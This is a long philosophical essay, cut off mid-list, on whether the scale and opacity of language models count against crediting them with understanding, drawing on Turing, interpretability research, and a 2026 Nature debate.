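# Scale and opacity as objections to machine intelligence

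## What Turing foresaw and what is new

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets by working through examples. The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks that read and write text. The largest learn from more text than any person could read, and the engineers who build them cannot explain in detail how they arrive at an answer. Critics of machine intelligence have built arguments on both facts. Some argue from scale, the size of a network and of the data it learns from. They say that a system with so much stored material can give good answers without understanding. Others argue from opacity, which means that a system's makers and users cannot explain, in terms they can follow, how it gets from input to output. They say that nobody is entitled to credit such a system with understanding. Both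 arguments raise the question of whether size or opacity disqualifies a system from counting as intelligent.

Evidence on the question now comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of trained networks, but the debate is much older. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He then answered nine objections, none of which was that a machine is too large or too obscure. They were the theological objection, the "heads in the sand" objection that thinking machines would be too dreadful, the mathematical objection from Gödel's theorem, Lady Lovelace's objection that a machine originates nothing, and arguments from consciousness, from various disabilities, from the continuity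 of the nervous system, from the informality of human behaviour and from extrasensory perception.

### Opacity in Turing's account

Turing wanted the imitation game to admit machines that work even though their builders, having used largely experimental methods, cannot satisfactorily describe how. He went on to restrict the game to digital computers for a separate reason, which was that a rule allowing every technique might have let in a human being grown from a single cell. A digital computer can still be obscure to the people who built it, and Turing returned to this point when he discussed machines that learn.

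Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside it, while still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer struggles to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing used the learning machine's opacity to answer one objection to machine intelligence. Ada Lovelace had written in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing observed that this view looks strange when the teacher does not know what is happening inside the machine.

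Turing went further about 1951 in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme. He suggested that a highly competent schoolmaster should educate the machine, and that the schoolmaster should have no detailed knowledge of its inner workings. The teacher's ignorance, which the 1950 paper had treated as a likely side effect of teaching, was now a condition of the experiment.

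A small program can also be opaque. Turing set one up on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. When an operator entered a sixteen-figure number, the program returned another within two seconds. Turing knew exactly what the program did, but he defied anyone who saw only its inputs and outputs to predict its answer to a new number. The developers of a modern language model can inspect every number inside it and still lack most of what Turing knew about his program.

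### Storage and teaching

Turing underestimated the scale needed. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. He said he would be surprised if the game required more storage, at least against a blind opponent.

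For comparison, take 10¹² parameters as a round figure for a large language model of 2026, with 16 binary digits for each parameter:

10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ binary digits, and 1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁹ = 16,000.

In raw capacity, such a model holds roughly 16,000 times Turing's figure of 10⁹ digits. He put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ digits, so the parameters take up as much room as about 8,000 sets. The engineers who got machines to converse used far more than 10⁹ digits, but that does not prove that 10⁹ could never suffice.

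The excess probably would not have troubled Turing. The Manchester machine had a capacity of about 165,000 binary digits, so he was already predicting a machine some 6,000 times larger, and he never treated that growth as an objection. He argued that people believe machines can do only a few narrow things largely because the machines they have seen have very little storage, and that to criticize a machine for lacking diversity of behaviour is just to say that it lacks storage capacity. He also cited estimates for the human brain that ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, although he inclined to the lower values. The model's 1.6 × 10¹³ digits fall inside that range. Anyone who objects to the machine's size alone would have to explain why the same objection does not apply to the brain, so an objection from scale needs a further premise about what the machine does with its storage.

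Turing also underestimated how much teaching a machine would need. Writing the program by hand seemed hopeless to him. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years, even if they discarded nothing. He proposed instead to write a program that simulated a child's mind, which he pictured as a notebook with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and then to educate it. As a first approximation, he assumed that this would take about as much work as educating a human child. Language models train on vastly more words than a child hears, and no schoolmaster delivers them. Turing had worried that a pupil who learns only from rewards and punishments can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so he wanted a second channel for instructions in language. Modern training avoids this shortage by using the text itself to correct the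 model at every word.

### How training produces a model that nobody can follow

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before training, engineers choose an architecture, the fixed plan of how many artificial neurons the network has and how they connect, and give the parameters starting values, usually random. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the general procedure for networks that learn from labelled examples, such as pictures of animals paired with the animals' names. For a language model, nobody has to write the labels, because the label for any stretch of text is the token that follows it.

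Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The network receives a stretch of text, for instance "She poured the tea into the", and computes a probability for every token it could write next.
2. A loss function turns the gap between this forecast and the real next token into a number. Language models usually use the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token, L = −ln *p*. If "cup" came next and the network gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6; at a probability of 0.5 it would be about 0.7.
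3. The training program computes how a slight change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L, where θ stands for all the parameters together, ∇L for the slope of the loss and η for the size of the step. Engineers call this gradient descent.

After a very large number of such steps, the engineers test the network on text they kept out of the training data. Companies then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, again by adjusting the parameters.

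Nothing in the cycle specifies how the network should arrive at its forecasts. Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. Engineers write the learning algorithm and understand it line by line. Gradient descent produces the learned algorithm as a list of numbers, without comments explaining what they do.

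Every parameter can be inspected, though reading 10¹² of them at one a second would take a person about 32,000 years. The larger problem is that a single parameter means nothing alone, and a single neuron means little. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) give the leading explanation in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. When a network processes a token, the activity of the neurons in one layer forms a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. The network seems to represent each property or thing it has learned to distinguish as a direction in that space, called a feature. A layer with *N* neurons has room for only *N* directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and networks appear to exploit this by packing in many more features than they have neurons.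 This packing, called superposition, causes some interference between features. It also means that one neuron may take part in dozens or hundreds of features, so nobody can assign it a single function. Beckmann and Queloz treat superposition as a working hypothesis that later research may overturn.

### What kind of opacity

Philosophers had terms for this opacity before language models became prominent. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, trace them to Paul Humphreys, who wrote in 2004 about computer simulations in which most of the steps cannot be directly inspected and verified. As Creel recounts, Humphreys offered a looser definition in 2009, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. Some opacity has ordinary causes, such as a company's secrecy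 or a user's lack of training, but the philosophical puzzle concerns the opacity that remains when skilled people have full access.

Humphreys's definition makes opacity a relation between a process, a person and a time. Good research can make a network less opaque to its makers from one year to the next without changing any of its parameters. So if understanding is something a network has or lacks in itself, opacity cannot take it away. At most, it leaves observers without grounds for judging whether the network understands. This inference fails only for those who think that intelligence lies partly in the observer's response. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, attributes that view to Turing, who remarked that explaining a machine removes the temptation to call it intelligent.

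Creel distinguishes three things one may not know about a system: which algorithm it carries out, how the code realises that algorithm, and what happened on a particular run, with its particular hardware and data. One can know any of these without knowing the others. She also points out that a person who can read every line of code may still not see how the lines produce the result. One can examine a fast calculation at leisure once it has finished, so speed is not the obstacle Humphreys had suggested. In Creel's terms, the developers of a language model can know the learning algorithm, the code and the details of a run, but they lack a description of the learned algorithm at a level a person could follow.

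Doboszewski and Elder credit the philosopher Florian Boge with a further distinction, between opacity about *how* a network learns and opacity about *what* it has learned. How a network learns is hard to understand in its own right, and Stein and Raidl compare training to complex systems in nature. Small differences in the starting values can grow into large ones, the updates feed back on one another, and the whole process depends on the training data. Because these properties are part of how networks learn, Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity will never go away, even for designers with complete access.

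The difficulty of tracing how training set each parameter is a reason for modesty about training, but it matters less for claims about the finished network. Whether a network grasps arithmetic depends on what it computes now, and a researcher may discover that without knowing the history of each parameter. For this reason, most interpretability work studies what networks compute.

Opacity also bears on trust, which is separate from understanding. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can show that an opaque method is reliable without examining its inner workings, provided that its results can be checked independently by other methods. Passing such checks does not require understanding, since even a thermometer can do it. A good record therefore justifies relying on a language model's answers within the range of the checks, but it does not settle whether the model understands anything.

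### Six objections

Most of that dispute concerns six objections. Three of them (hidden-process, memorisation and contaminated-test) challenge the evidence for understanding. The other three (known-mechanism, own-reasons and data-quantity) depend on a claim about what understanding is.

According to the hidden-process objection, we cannot credit the network with understanding based on its answers alone, because good answers can come from many processes, with or without understanding, and we cannot see which one the network uses. The objection concerns what observers can justifiably claim, so it could hold even if the network understands a great deal.

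According to the memorisation objection, the machine retrieves its answers instead of working them out, and retrieval takes no understanding. The argument is that networks can store what they train on, and so much training data will contain the answer to most questions, or to very similar ones. The extreme case is the lookup table that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, a machine that stores a reply to every possible remark. Turing considered a simpler form of the worry. He compared his game to the oral examination by which teachers find out whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion", and he set aside as an easy contrivance any machine that plays back a recording of someone reading a sonnet. Hardly anyone disputes that playback falls short of understanding, but whether a given answer was playback is an open question of fact.

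The contaminated-test objection challenges tests of machine understanding. A test shows understanding only if it presents new cases. If the questions or answers were in the training data, the cases were not new, and the score proves nothing about understanding. Even if the objection fully succeeds, it only removes one piece of evidence, and both sides can still look for a better test.

According to the known-mechanism objection, a language model predicts tokens by statistics, and this is enough to explain its behaviour without adding understanding. Beckmann and Queloz describe a common version, in which the model in effect counts how often words follow one another and matches the patterns at enormous scale. They reply that the training task reveals little about how a network performs it. The reply is sound, but it does not answer critics who would dismiss any mechanism at all. Turing had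 met such critics. He noted that when someone describes the method by which a machine might do something impressive, people tend to find the method "rather base", whatever it is. Their argument rests on the idea that understanding and mechanical explanation exclude each other, so no discovery about the mechanism could change their minds.

According to the own-reasons objection, anyone who understands can explain why they answered as they did, and a network cannot, so it does not understand. Turing's imagined examination includes a similar test. The examiner asks a machine that has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and it replies that the line would not scan. But the example also shows that explaining an answer can mean two things. "It wouldn't scan" is a good reason for the choice of words, but it does not report what went on inside the poet when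 the words came. The objection is much more demanding if it requires such a report, which people may not be able to give.

The final objection is about the quantity of data. According to this objection, a learner that understands its subject can learn a lot from a few examples, but a language model needs vastly more examples than a child, so it does not learn by understanding. The first premise ties understanding to how efficiently a learner learns. A defender of the machine can grant that training was inefficient and still ask what the trained network can do, since the argument is directly about only the learning process.

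The hidden-process and known-mechanism objections are hard to combine, because the first assumes that nobody knows the process behind a machine's behaviour and the second assumes that we know it well enough to rule out intelligence. A critic can hold both only by distinguishing the training task, which is known, from the learned algorithm, which is largely unknown. But then the training task alone does not explain the behaviour, so to support the known-mechanism objection the critic also needs evidence about what happens inside the machine.

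### What would count as understanding

Weighing such evidence requires a standard. Beckmann and Queloz start from an idea common among philosophers of knowledge, that to understand a subject is to grasp how its parts connect, well enough to handle new cases. The choice of standard affects what the evidence can show. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing quotes, said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only when it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. If feeling is essential, as on an account like Jefferson's, no finding about a network's internal connections could settle the matter by itself. Beckmann and Queloz's standard makes such findings the right evidence to look for, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding that the findings might reveal.

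Conceptual understanding is the ability to register different appearances of a thing as appearances of the same thing. In a network, features provide this ability. Beckmann and Queloz cite a feature for eyes that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, the colon in a typed smiley, and code that draws eyes. These inputs share hardly any symbols, so counting neighbouring words would not explain the feature's behaviour well.

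State-of-the-world understanding adds facts that could have been otherwise. A network has to learn from its data that Marie Curie was a physicist, because the concept of a physicist does not include that fact. It can store the fact as a link from one feature to another. It can also keep an internal record of a changing situation and update it as it processes more text.

Principled understanding means grasping the rule that unites separate facts. In a network, it is a procedure that gives the right output for a whole class of inputs, including inputs absent from the training data. Such a procedure needs a circuit, a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out one computation. The simplest well-studied circuit, the induction head, completes repeated patterns. If a text mentions Michael Jordan and later has "Michael" again, an early part of the network has already marked the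 token "Jordan" as following "Michael". At the second "Michael", a later part matches it with that mark and raises the probability of "Jordan". The circuit works equally well on sequences of random tokens, so it cannot be a stored association between two names. Beckmann and Queloz do not count it as principled understanding, because it unites no facts about a subject, but it shows what a general procedure inside a network looks like. They add that researchers first found it in a two-layer toy network, and that the evidence for it in large models is mainly behavioural.

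To establish that a feature or circuit is really there, researchers can use a probe, a small model trained to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. In the simplest case, the researcher collects many activity patterns *x*, labels each by whether the property was present in the input, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w*·*x* + *b* is positive when the property is present and negative when it is absent. If the probe then succeeds on new inputs, the activity carries the information. But if the contrasting examples were badly chosen, a probe trained on sentences about politicians may be detecting politics in general, or people.

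A deeper limit of probes is that they find only correlations. Information can be present in a network's activity without affecting what the network does next. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers intervene on its internal activity, for example by strengthening or reversing a feature or switching off a circuit, and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. The prediction has to be specific, because almost any rough interference will change a network's answers somehow. If editing the supposed record of one fact changes only the answers that depend on that fact, and in the predicted direction, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Beckmann and Queloz therefore call a feature a representation only if it helps cause the relevant behaviour and the network's use of it explains why the behaviour succeeds.

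An intervention of this kind addresses the hidden-process objection, that we cannot see which process is at work, by testing a claim about that process. The test covers only the task the researchers examined. Beckmann and Queloz stress that a single network can answer one question from a memorised fragment, another by a rule of thumb and a third by a general procedure, and may even use several of these at once on the same question.

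## An exchange in Nature on whether brains and language models are equally opaque

In daily life, people credit one another with understanding without examining anyone's brain. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) built a case for machine intelligence on this fact in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February. Critics replied there and elsewhere. Some objected that good answers reveal little about the process behind them. Alfredo Vannacci objected that we already know the process behind a language model's answers but do not yet fully understand the one behind a person's.

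### The argument from behaviour

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They draw no exact line, but humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator, however well it calculates, clearly does not. In an article for the University of California, Erika Johnson describes the evidence they consider as a series of tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models have reached the first two tiers. On conversation, Johnson cites a test from March 2025 in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent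 of the time, much more often than they chose the real people.

The argument from performance to intelligence relies on a comparison with people. In a passage reproduced in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues point out that nobody judges another person's intelligence by trying to "peer inside their heads". People go by what others say and do. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates, and Chen and colleagues think the same applies to machines.

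Philosophers call this reasoning inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain what one has observed. Proudfoot quotes an early version from the philosopher James Moor, who wrote in 1976 that his belief that another person can think is part of his theory for explaining that person's actions. He saw no reason why he could not learn about a computer's thinking in the same way.

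Several philosophers objected to the standard before they considered the evidence. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, accuses Chen and colleagues of begging the question. He separates the metaphysical question of what machine intelligence would be from the epistemological question of how we could detect it, and says we must answer both before we can establish that a machine is intelligent. Chen and colleagues deliberately avoid defining intelligence and work from real and imaginary cases, such as Einstein, aliens and oracles. Feser's distinction also matters for interpretability research, because nobody can look for intelligence inside a network without some idea of what it would look like there.

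In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the comment's title may be yes in one sense and no in another. Daniel Story, writing on Daily Nous, says Chen and colleagues use their definition inconsistently. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they call the demand for a body anthropocentric when critics point out that many human tasks involve moving one. Will Conner, on the same page, thinks they deal too quickly with the suggestion that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues had replied that the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately but only when asked, would count as intelligent without any goals of its own.

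These complaints affect how much the term "general intelligence" covers. They do not settle whether good answers are evidence of understanding in a narrower field, such as arithmetic or chess, and most of the dispute about opacity is over that question.

### The charge of double standards

Chen and colleagues' comparison with people answers the hidden-process objection, the claim that a machine should get no credit for understanding as long as nobody can see how it reached its answers. A teacher who hears a student explain a proof does not know what happened in the student's brain either. If ignorance of the process rules out crediting the machine, it should also rule out crediting the student. Critics who credit only the student are applying a double standard unless they have another reason for treating the machine differently.

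Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus press the objection anyway in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which expands on their short reply in *Nature*. They draw on cognitive psychology, which long ago established that different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a classic 1964 experiment, researchers trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that this success does not imply abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the task.

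Quattrociocchi and colleagues' example from language models is a study in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same classifications as the people. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, the people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to classify with confidence, even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that the matching answers concealed a large difference in how people and models reached them.

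The study is good evidence against trusting a single score. It is weaker evidence that behaviour cannot reveal the process, because the researchers found the difference by studying more behaviour, in this case how confidence changed with the evidence. Chen and colleagues could accept the result and ask for wider tests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that similar behaviour alone gives no insight into whether the underlying processes support judgement or reliable generalisation. If that were true without qualification, it would also be true of people, and the charge of double standards would be justified.

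### Why it matters that the speaker is human

The philosopher Tim Maudlin answers the charge in a signed comment on Daily Nous. He agrees that we attribute intelligence by inference to the best explanation, but says the inference must take account of all the available information, including the fact that a speaker is human. In his view, each of us starts from our own case and attributes intelligence to others when we have good reason to think they are doing something appropriately similar to what we do. A normal human brain gives us such a reason, even though nobody understands how the brain does it. Maudlin holds that output alone would never be enough, since a sufficiently large table of stored replies could produce the same output.

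He compares the case to shopping for fruit. In a grocery store, a quick look is enough to tell that something grew on a plant. If a shopper learned that many people had spent a long time making objects that look like fruit, and that some might be on the shelves, it would be rational to stop relying on a quick look. Nobody would accuse the shopper of bias against artificial fruit.

Maudlin calls this proper confirmation-theoretic reasoning, and the standard rule for updating odds shows how it works:

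odds after the answers = odds before × P(answers given understanding) ÷ P(answers given no understanding)

Some invented numbers illustrate the rule. Suppose the odds that an adult stranger understands everyday arithmetic are 50 to 1 before they speak, and that good answers are ten times as likely from someone who understands it as from someone who doesn't. After good answers, the odds are 500 to 1. For a machine trained to continue human text, someone might start at 1 to 10, and might think good answers only twice as likely with understanding as without it, because imitation would often produce them anyway. After the same answers, the odds are only 1 to 5. The same rule can therefore lead to opposite verdicts on the stranger and the machine, so the difference does not prove a double standard.

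The same calculation applies to Chen and colleagues' point about accumulating evidence. Five independent tests with a ratio of 2 each would multiply the machine's odds by 32, raising them from 1:10 to about 3:1. But the tests are independent only if a machine without understanding would need separate luck to pass each one. If the training text contains material that helps with all five, a machine that passes one is likely to pass the rest whether or not it understands, so the later tests add little evidence. How far the evidence accumulates therefore depends on how the machine produces its answers.

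Maudlin has shown that background information is legitimate evidence, but not how much weight it deserves. He says the inference would be much more plausible for a living being, even a silicon-based alien, which would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, than for a machine built by a large team of engineers. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) grant that we have much more evidence when we meet a human face to face, because that person acts as we do and has a body like ours. But they find it hard to see why skin or a circulatory system should matter in principle to having a mind. By default, they attribute mental states to anything that converses coherently and knowledgeably, until someone gives a specific reason not to.

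On either view, evidence from inside the machine could change the result. Maudlin rejects the inference for present computers because of what we now know about how they came about and how they work. If the question is whether the machine does something appropriately similar to what we do, then finding out what it does would provide relevant evidence. Maudlin does not specify which similarities would be appropriate, however, and critics and defenders of machine intelligence could disagree about that even if they agreed on every detail of how a network works.

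### Vannacci's reply

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we already know enough about how language models work. He says that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes and compare their outputs, but that this symmetry is fictitious. Human intelligence is a natural phenomenon, the one from which we get the concept of intelligence, and we do not yet fully understand the mechanisms that produce it. But engineers design and build language models, and we know their operating principles, which Vannacci describes as the statistical optimisation of token prediction.

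Vannacci also argues that when we attribute intelligence to people, we have no alternative explanation of their behaviour and need none. For a language model, he says, the known mechanism is an alternative, and it explains the behaviour without assuming that the model understands anything. He does not rule out general intelligence in a machine, but says that establishing it would require evidence that the known generative mechanism alone cannot fully account for the system's behaviour.

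This is the known-mechanism objection, and its premise is the opposite of Quattrociocchi and colleagues'. A critic who used both objections would deny a machine credit whether its workings were hidden or known. No discovery could then count in the machine's favour, so the critic's verdict would not depend on evidence.

Vannacci's own position is more careful, because he concedes that these models' internal complexity makes it difficult to retrace the steps that lead to an output. He can consistently say that we know the general principle but not the steps. He then has to maintain that the principle is a sufficient explanation whatever the steps turn out to be. That is a very strong claim, because it covers a network that looks up stored answers, one that applies a general rule, and even one that happened to carry out the same computations as a human brain.

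Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, disputes how much we know. Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems, and that we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged. Vannacci is talking about the training procedure, whereas Bergen is talking about what it produced.

The comparison with brains is also less one-sided than Vannacci suggests. A researcher with access to a language model can record the activity of every neuron, repeat a run exactly and change one number at a time. None of this is possible with a living human brain, which is much more opaque in that respect. However, the general principle that language models are "trained to predict tokens" has a rough counterpart for people, which is that natural selection shaped their brains for survival and reproduction. That is true and important, but few would say it sufficiently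 explains how a mathematician finds a proof, let alone shows that she does not understand it.

### The training objective and what the network learns

The known-mechanism objection is strongest as a warning about incentives. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) defend the claim that language models represent the world, but they begin with reasons to doubt it. Training rewards good predictions about text and, in a second phase, responses that people or other AI systems rate highly. Neither phase directly rewards representing the world or telling the truth. They say the open question is whether a model comes to represent the world as a *means* to its training objective.

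It could do so because a procedure can serve an objective that does not specify that procedure. A student whose only aim is to pass an examination may memorise old papers, or may find that learning the subject is more reliable. Knowing the student's aim does not tell us which the student did. Goldstein and Levinstein look for the answer in the network's activity, asking whether its internal states carry information about the world, cause the model's outputs, support familiar patterns of reasoning, and mirror the structure of what they represent. They argue from interpretability studies that language models meet all four conditions.

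Goldstein and Levinstein add a condition from theories on which a state represents something only if a process of selection, such as evolution, produced it. They think training is such a process. On these theories, the history that Vannacci cites as a substitute for understanding is part of what makes a network's internal states represent anything. Goldstein and Levinstein do not conclude that networks have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act, and they call the evidence for those dispositions inconclusive.

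Grzankowski and colleagues challenge a different part of the objection. They say one explanation makes another superfluous only if the two compete, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second, and the first is better. They doubt that either condition usually holds when someone offers token prediction as an explanation in place of a mental ability.

The explanations may be compatible, because next-token prediction on broad data covers a vast number of tasks, some of which involve reasoning. Predicting the token after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic task. A model may fail to learn to reason from such tasks, but nothing in the training objective prevents it from learning. Saying that a model only predicts tokens therefore does not settle whether it reasons, because it may predict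 some of them by reasoning.

Token prediction is the simpler explanation, since it adds no mental states. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that simplicity decides between two explanations only when they are otherwise equal, and that this one has almost no content. It can be applied afterwards to anything a model writes, but it doesn't help predict which problems the model will solve. If a model passes one test of tracking what another person believes, the hypothesis that it has a general ability to do so predicts that it will pass others. The rival hypothesis that it matches superficial patterns predicts that it will fail when the wording changes. Both hypotheses are compatible with token prediction, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

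Facts about training sometimes compete with a mental explanation. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of a model that says it has conscious experiences. The model was trained on text full of people describing their own experiences, and that training plausibly explains the statement completely, without the model having any experiences.

In the discussion on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the blog's host, Brian Leiter, says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to their training data, which contains courts' written decisions but not the unwritten considerations that often determine them. His explanation is more informative than "it predicts tokens" because it identifies what is missing from the data and what errors to expect. But a gap in the models' knowledge of judging doesn't show that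 they fail to understand law, since law students decide cases the same way and understand a fair amount of it.

A critic could go further than Vannacci and hold that a system with the wrong history cannot understand at all. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors argued in 2021 that text from a language model involves no communicative intent and no model of the reader's mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss this well-known argument and answer that a network might learn to represent people's intentions while predicting what they write, or when later training adjusts it to human preferences.

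### Could a brain meet Vannacci's demand?

Vannacci wants evidence of behaviour that the known generative mechanism cannot fully account for. No computer program could provide this, if the demand is taken literally. Every output of a language model follows from its parameters, its input and, where the program picks tokens at random, the random numbers it drew. With enough time, a person could do the same arithmetic on paper and get the same words. If an output ever failed to match, engineers would look for a hardware fault or an error in their description of the program, and would have no reason to conclude that the machine had become intelligent.

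A brain would be in the same position if it is a physical system and neuroscientists one day described its workings completely. Cells and chemistry would then fully explain every sentence the person spoke. By Vannacci's test, the person would pass before the description was complete and fail afterwards, even though the brain had not changed. Only someone who believes that human thought has a non-physical cause could expect a fully described brain to pass. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly observe that facts about matter in motion could in principle explain all human behaviour. They acknowledge that some philosophers think neurophysiological explanations compete with mental ones. But anyone who uses that view against language models must either apply it to people too or explain why it affects only machines.

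On a more charitable reading of the demand, the known mechanism is perhaps something narrower than everything the network computes, such as reproducing statistical associations between words. Researchers can then look for behaviour that this mechanism could not produce. A contributor to the Leiter Reports discussion mentions induction heads, the circuits that continue a repeated pattern even in random tokens, and says that explaining such findings as mere interpolation between training examples would be very strained. The same contributor warns that interpolation is hard to define for these models. In a space with very many dimensions, almost any new input lies outside the region that the training examples span, so nearly everything a network does with new inputs counts as extrapolation. It is more useful to ask whether interventions confirm that a network carries out a particular algorithm.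 Vannacci's demand is reasonable on the narrow reading, but meeting it requires the internal evidence that his letter treats as unnecessary.

### Turing on behaviour we can explain

On the literal reading, whether a person counted as intelligent would depend on the state of neuroscience. Turing came close to accepting something like this about machines. In a 1948 report, quoted by Proudfoot, he wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we are little tempted to imagine intelligence. One person might therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who had found out the rules of its behaviour, did not.

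Turing illustrated the idea with a chess experiment. It involves two rather poor players, A and C, and an operator, B, who works out a machine's moves by following written rules on paper. C sits in a separate room and plays against either A or the paper machine, and may find it quite difficult to tell which. Turing said he had carried out a version of the experiment, and that playing against such a machine gave a definite feeling of pitting one's wits against something alive. B has much less reason to share that feeling, because he follows the rules that produce the moves.

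Turing returned to the subject in a radio discussion in 1952. The mathematician Max Newman said that, as he understood the test, the judges were "not allowed to go behind the scenes" and criticise the machine's method. Turing agreed, and added that once people can see cause and effect at work in the brain, they regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" rather than thinking. His remark applies to brains as well as machines, so he would not have agreed with Vannacci that being able to explain how something works counts against its intelligence only if it is a machine.

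Newman's rule resembles Chen and colleagues' refusal to peer inside heads, but Proudfoot thinks that Turing had a different reason for it. On her reading, he was not using behaviour as evidence of hidden processes, because he did not believe that any inner process constitutes thinking. Nor did he identify thinking with behaviour. She points out that a behaviourist would have had no need of a deceived interrogator and could simply have set the machine some tasks. She attributes to Turing the view that intelligence is a response-dependent concept, like colour. On a simple theory of colour, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. The corresponding principle for computers gives only a sufficient condition:

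A computer is intelligent if, in an unrestricted imitation game, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator.

If Turing was right about how people react, successful interpretability research could make a machine seem less intelligent. Researchers who traced every step by which a network solved a geometry problem might well see only rules, as Turing's second man did, even if the steps amounted to an excellent method. This reaction would be a predictable effect of understanding the machine, and poor evidence that the machine had understood nothing.

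Under Proudfoot's principle, the researchers' reaction would not change the verdict, since the interrogator has to be average and Turing excluded experts on computing machines. Their knowledge would no more affect it than studying optics stops a tomato from being red. The verdict could change only if ordinary people learned so much about how networks work that the average interrogator no longer found them intelligent. By contrast, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the revised agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI requires a panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached artificial general intelligence, although if Turing was right, experts may be the people least inclined to recognise it.

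Those who think that understanding lies in the system and not in the observer can accept Turing's psychological observation without drawing his conclusion. They can reply that explaining something differs from explaining it away. A physiologist who describes how the heart's valves and muscle move blood has explained pumping, and nobody concludes that the heart does not really pump. But an investigator who finds a human player hidden inside a chess machine has explained the machine's skill away, because the skill was the player's. Looking inside a network could produce either result. Researchers who found that it had copied a geometry proof from its training data would have explained away its apparent grasp of the problem, but if they found a procedure that connects the relevant facts and works on new figures, they would have explained how it solves such problems. A critic who then refused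 to call this understanding because every step is visible would also have to deny understanding to a geometer whose brain had become equally easy to follow.

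## Block's lookup table and how much a network can store

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a list. Anyone who opened it would see that the list explained its conversational skill without any need for intelligence. Block used the machine to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. His machine has since become the model for the memorisation objection, the claim that a language model retrieves its answers instead of working them out.

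### How the machine works

Block began by improving the definition he meant to attack. Turing's test relies on a human judge, and people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock replies. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore replaced the judge with a stricter standard, which defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He chose the word "capacity" so the definition would still cover paralysed people and clever people who pretend to be stupid.

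He then described a machine that meets the standard:

1. Consider every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The number of these strings is enormous but finite.
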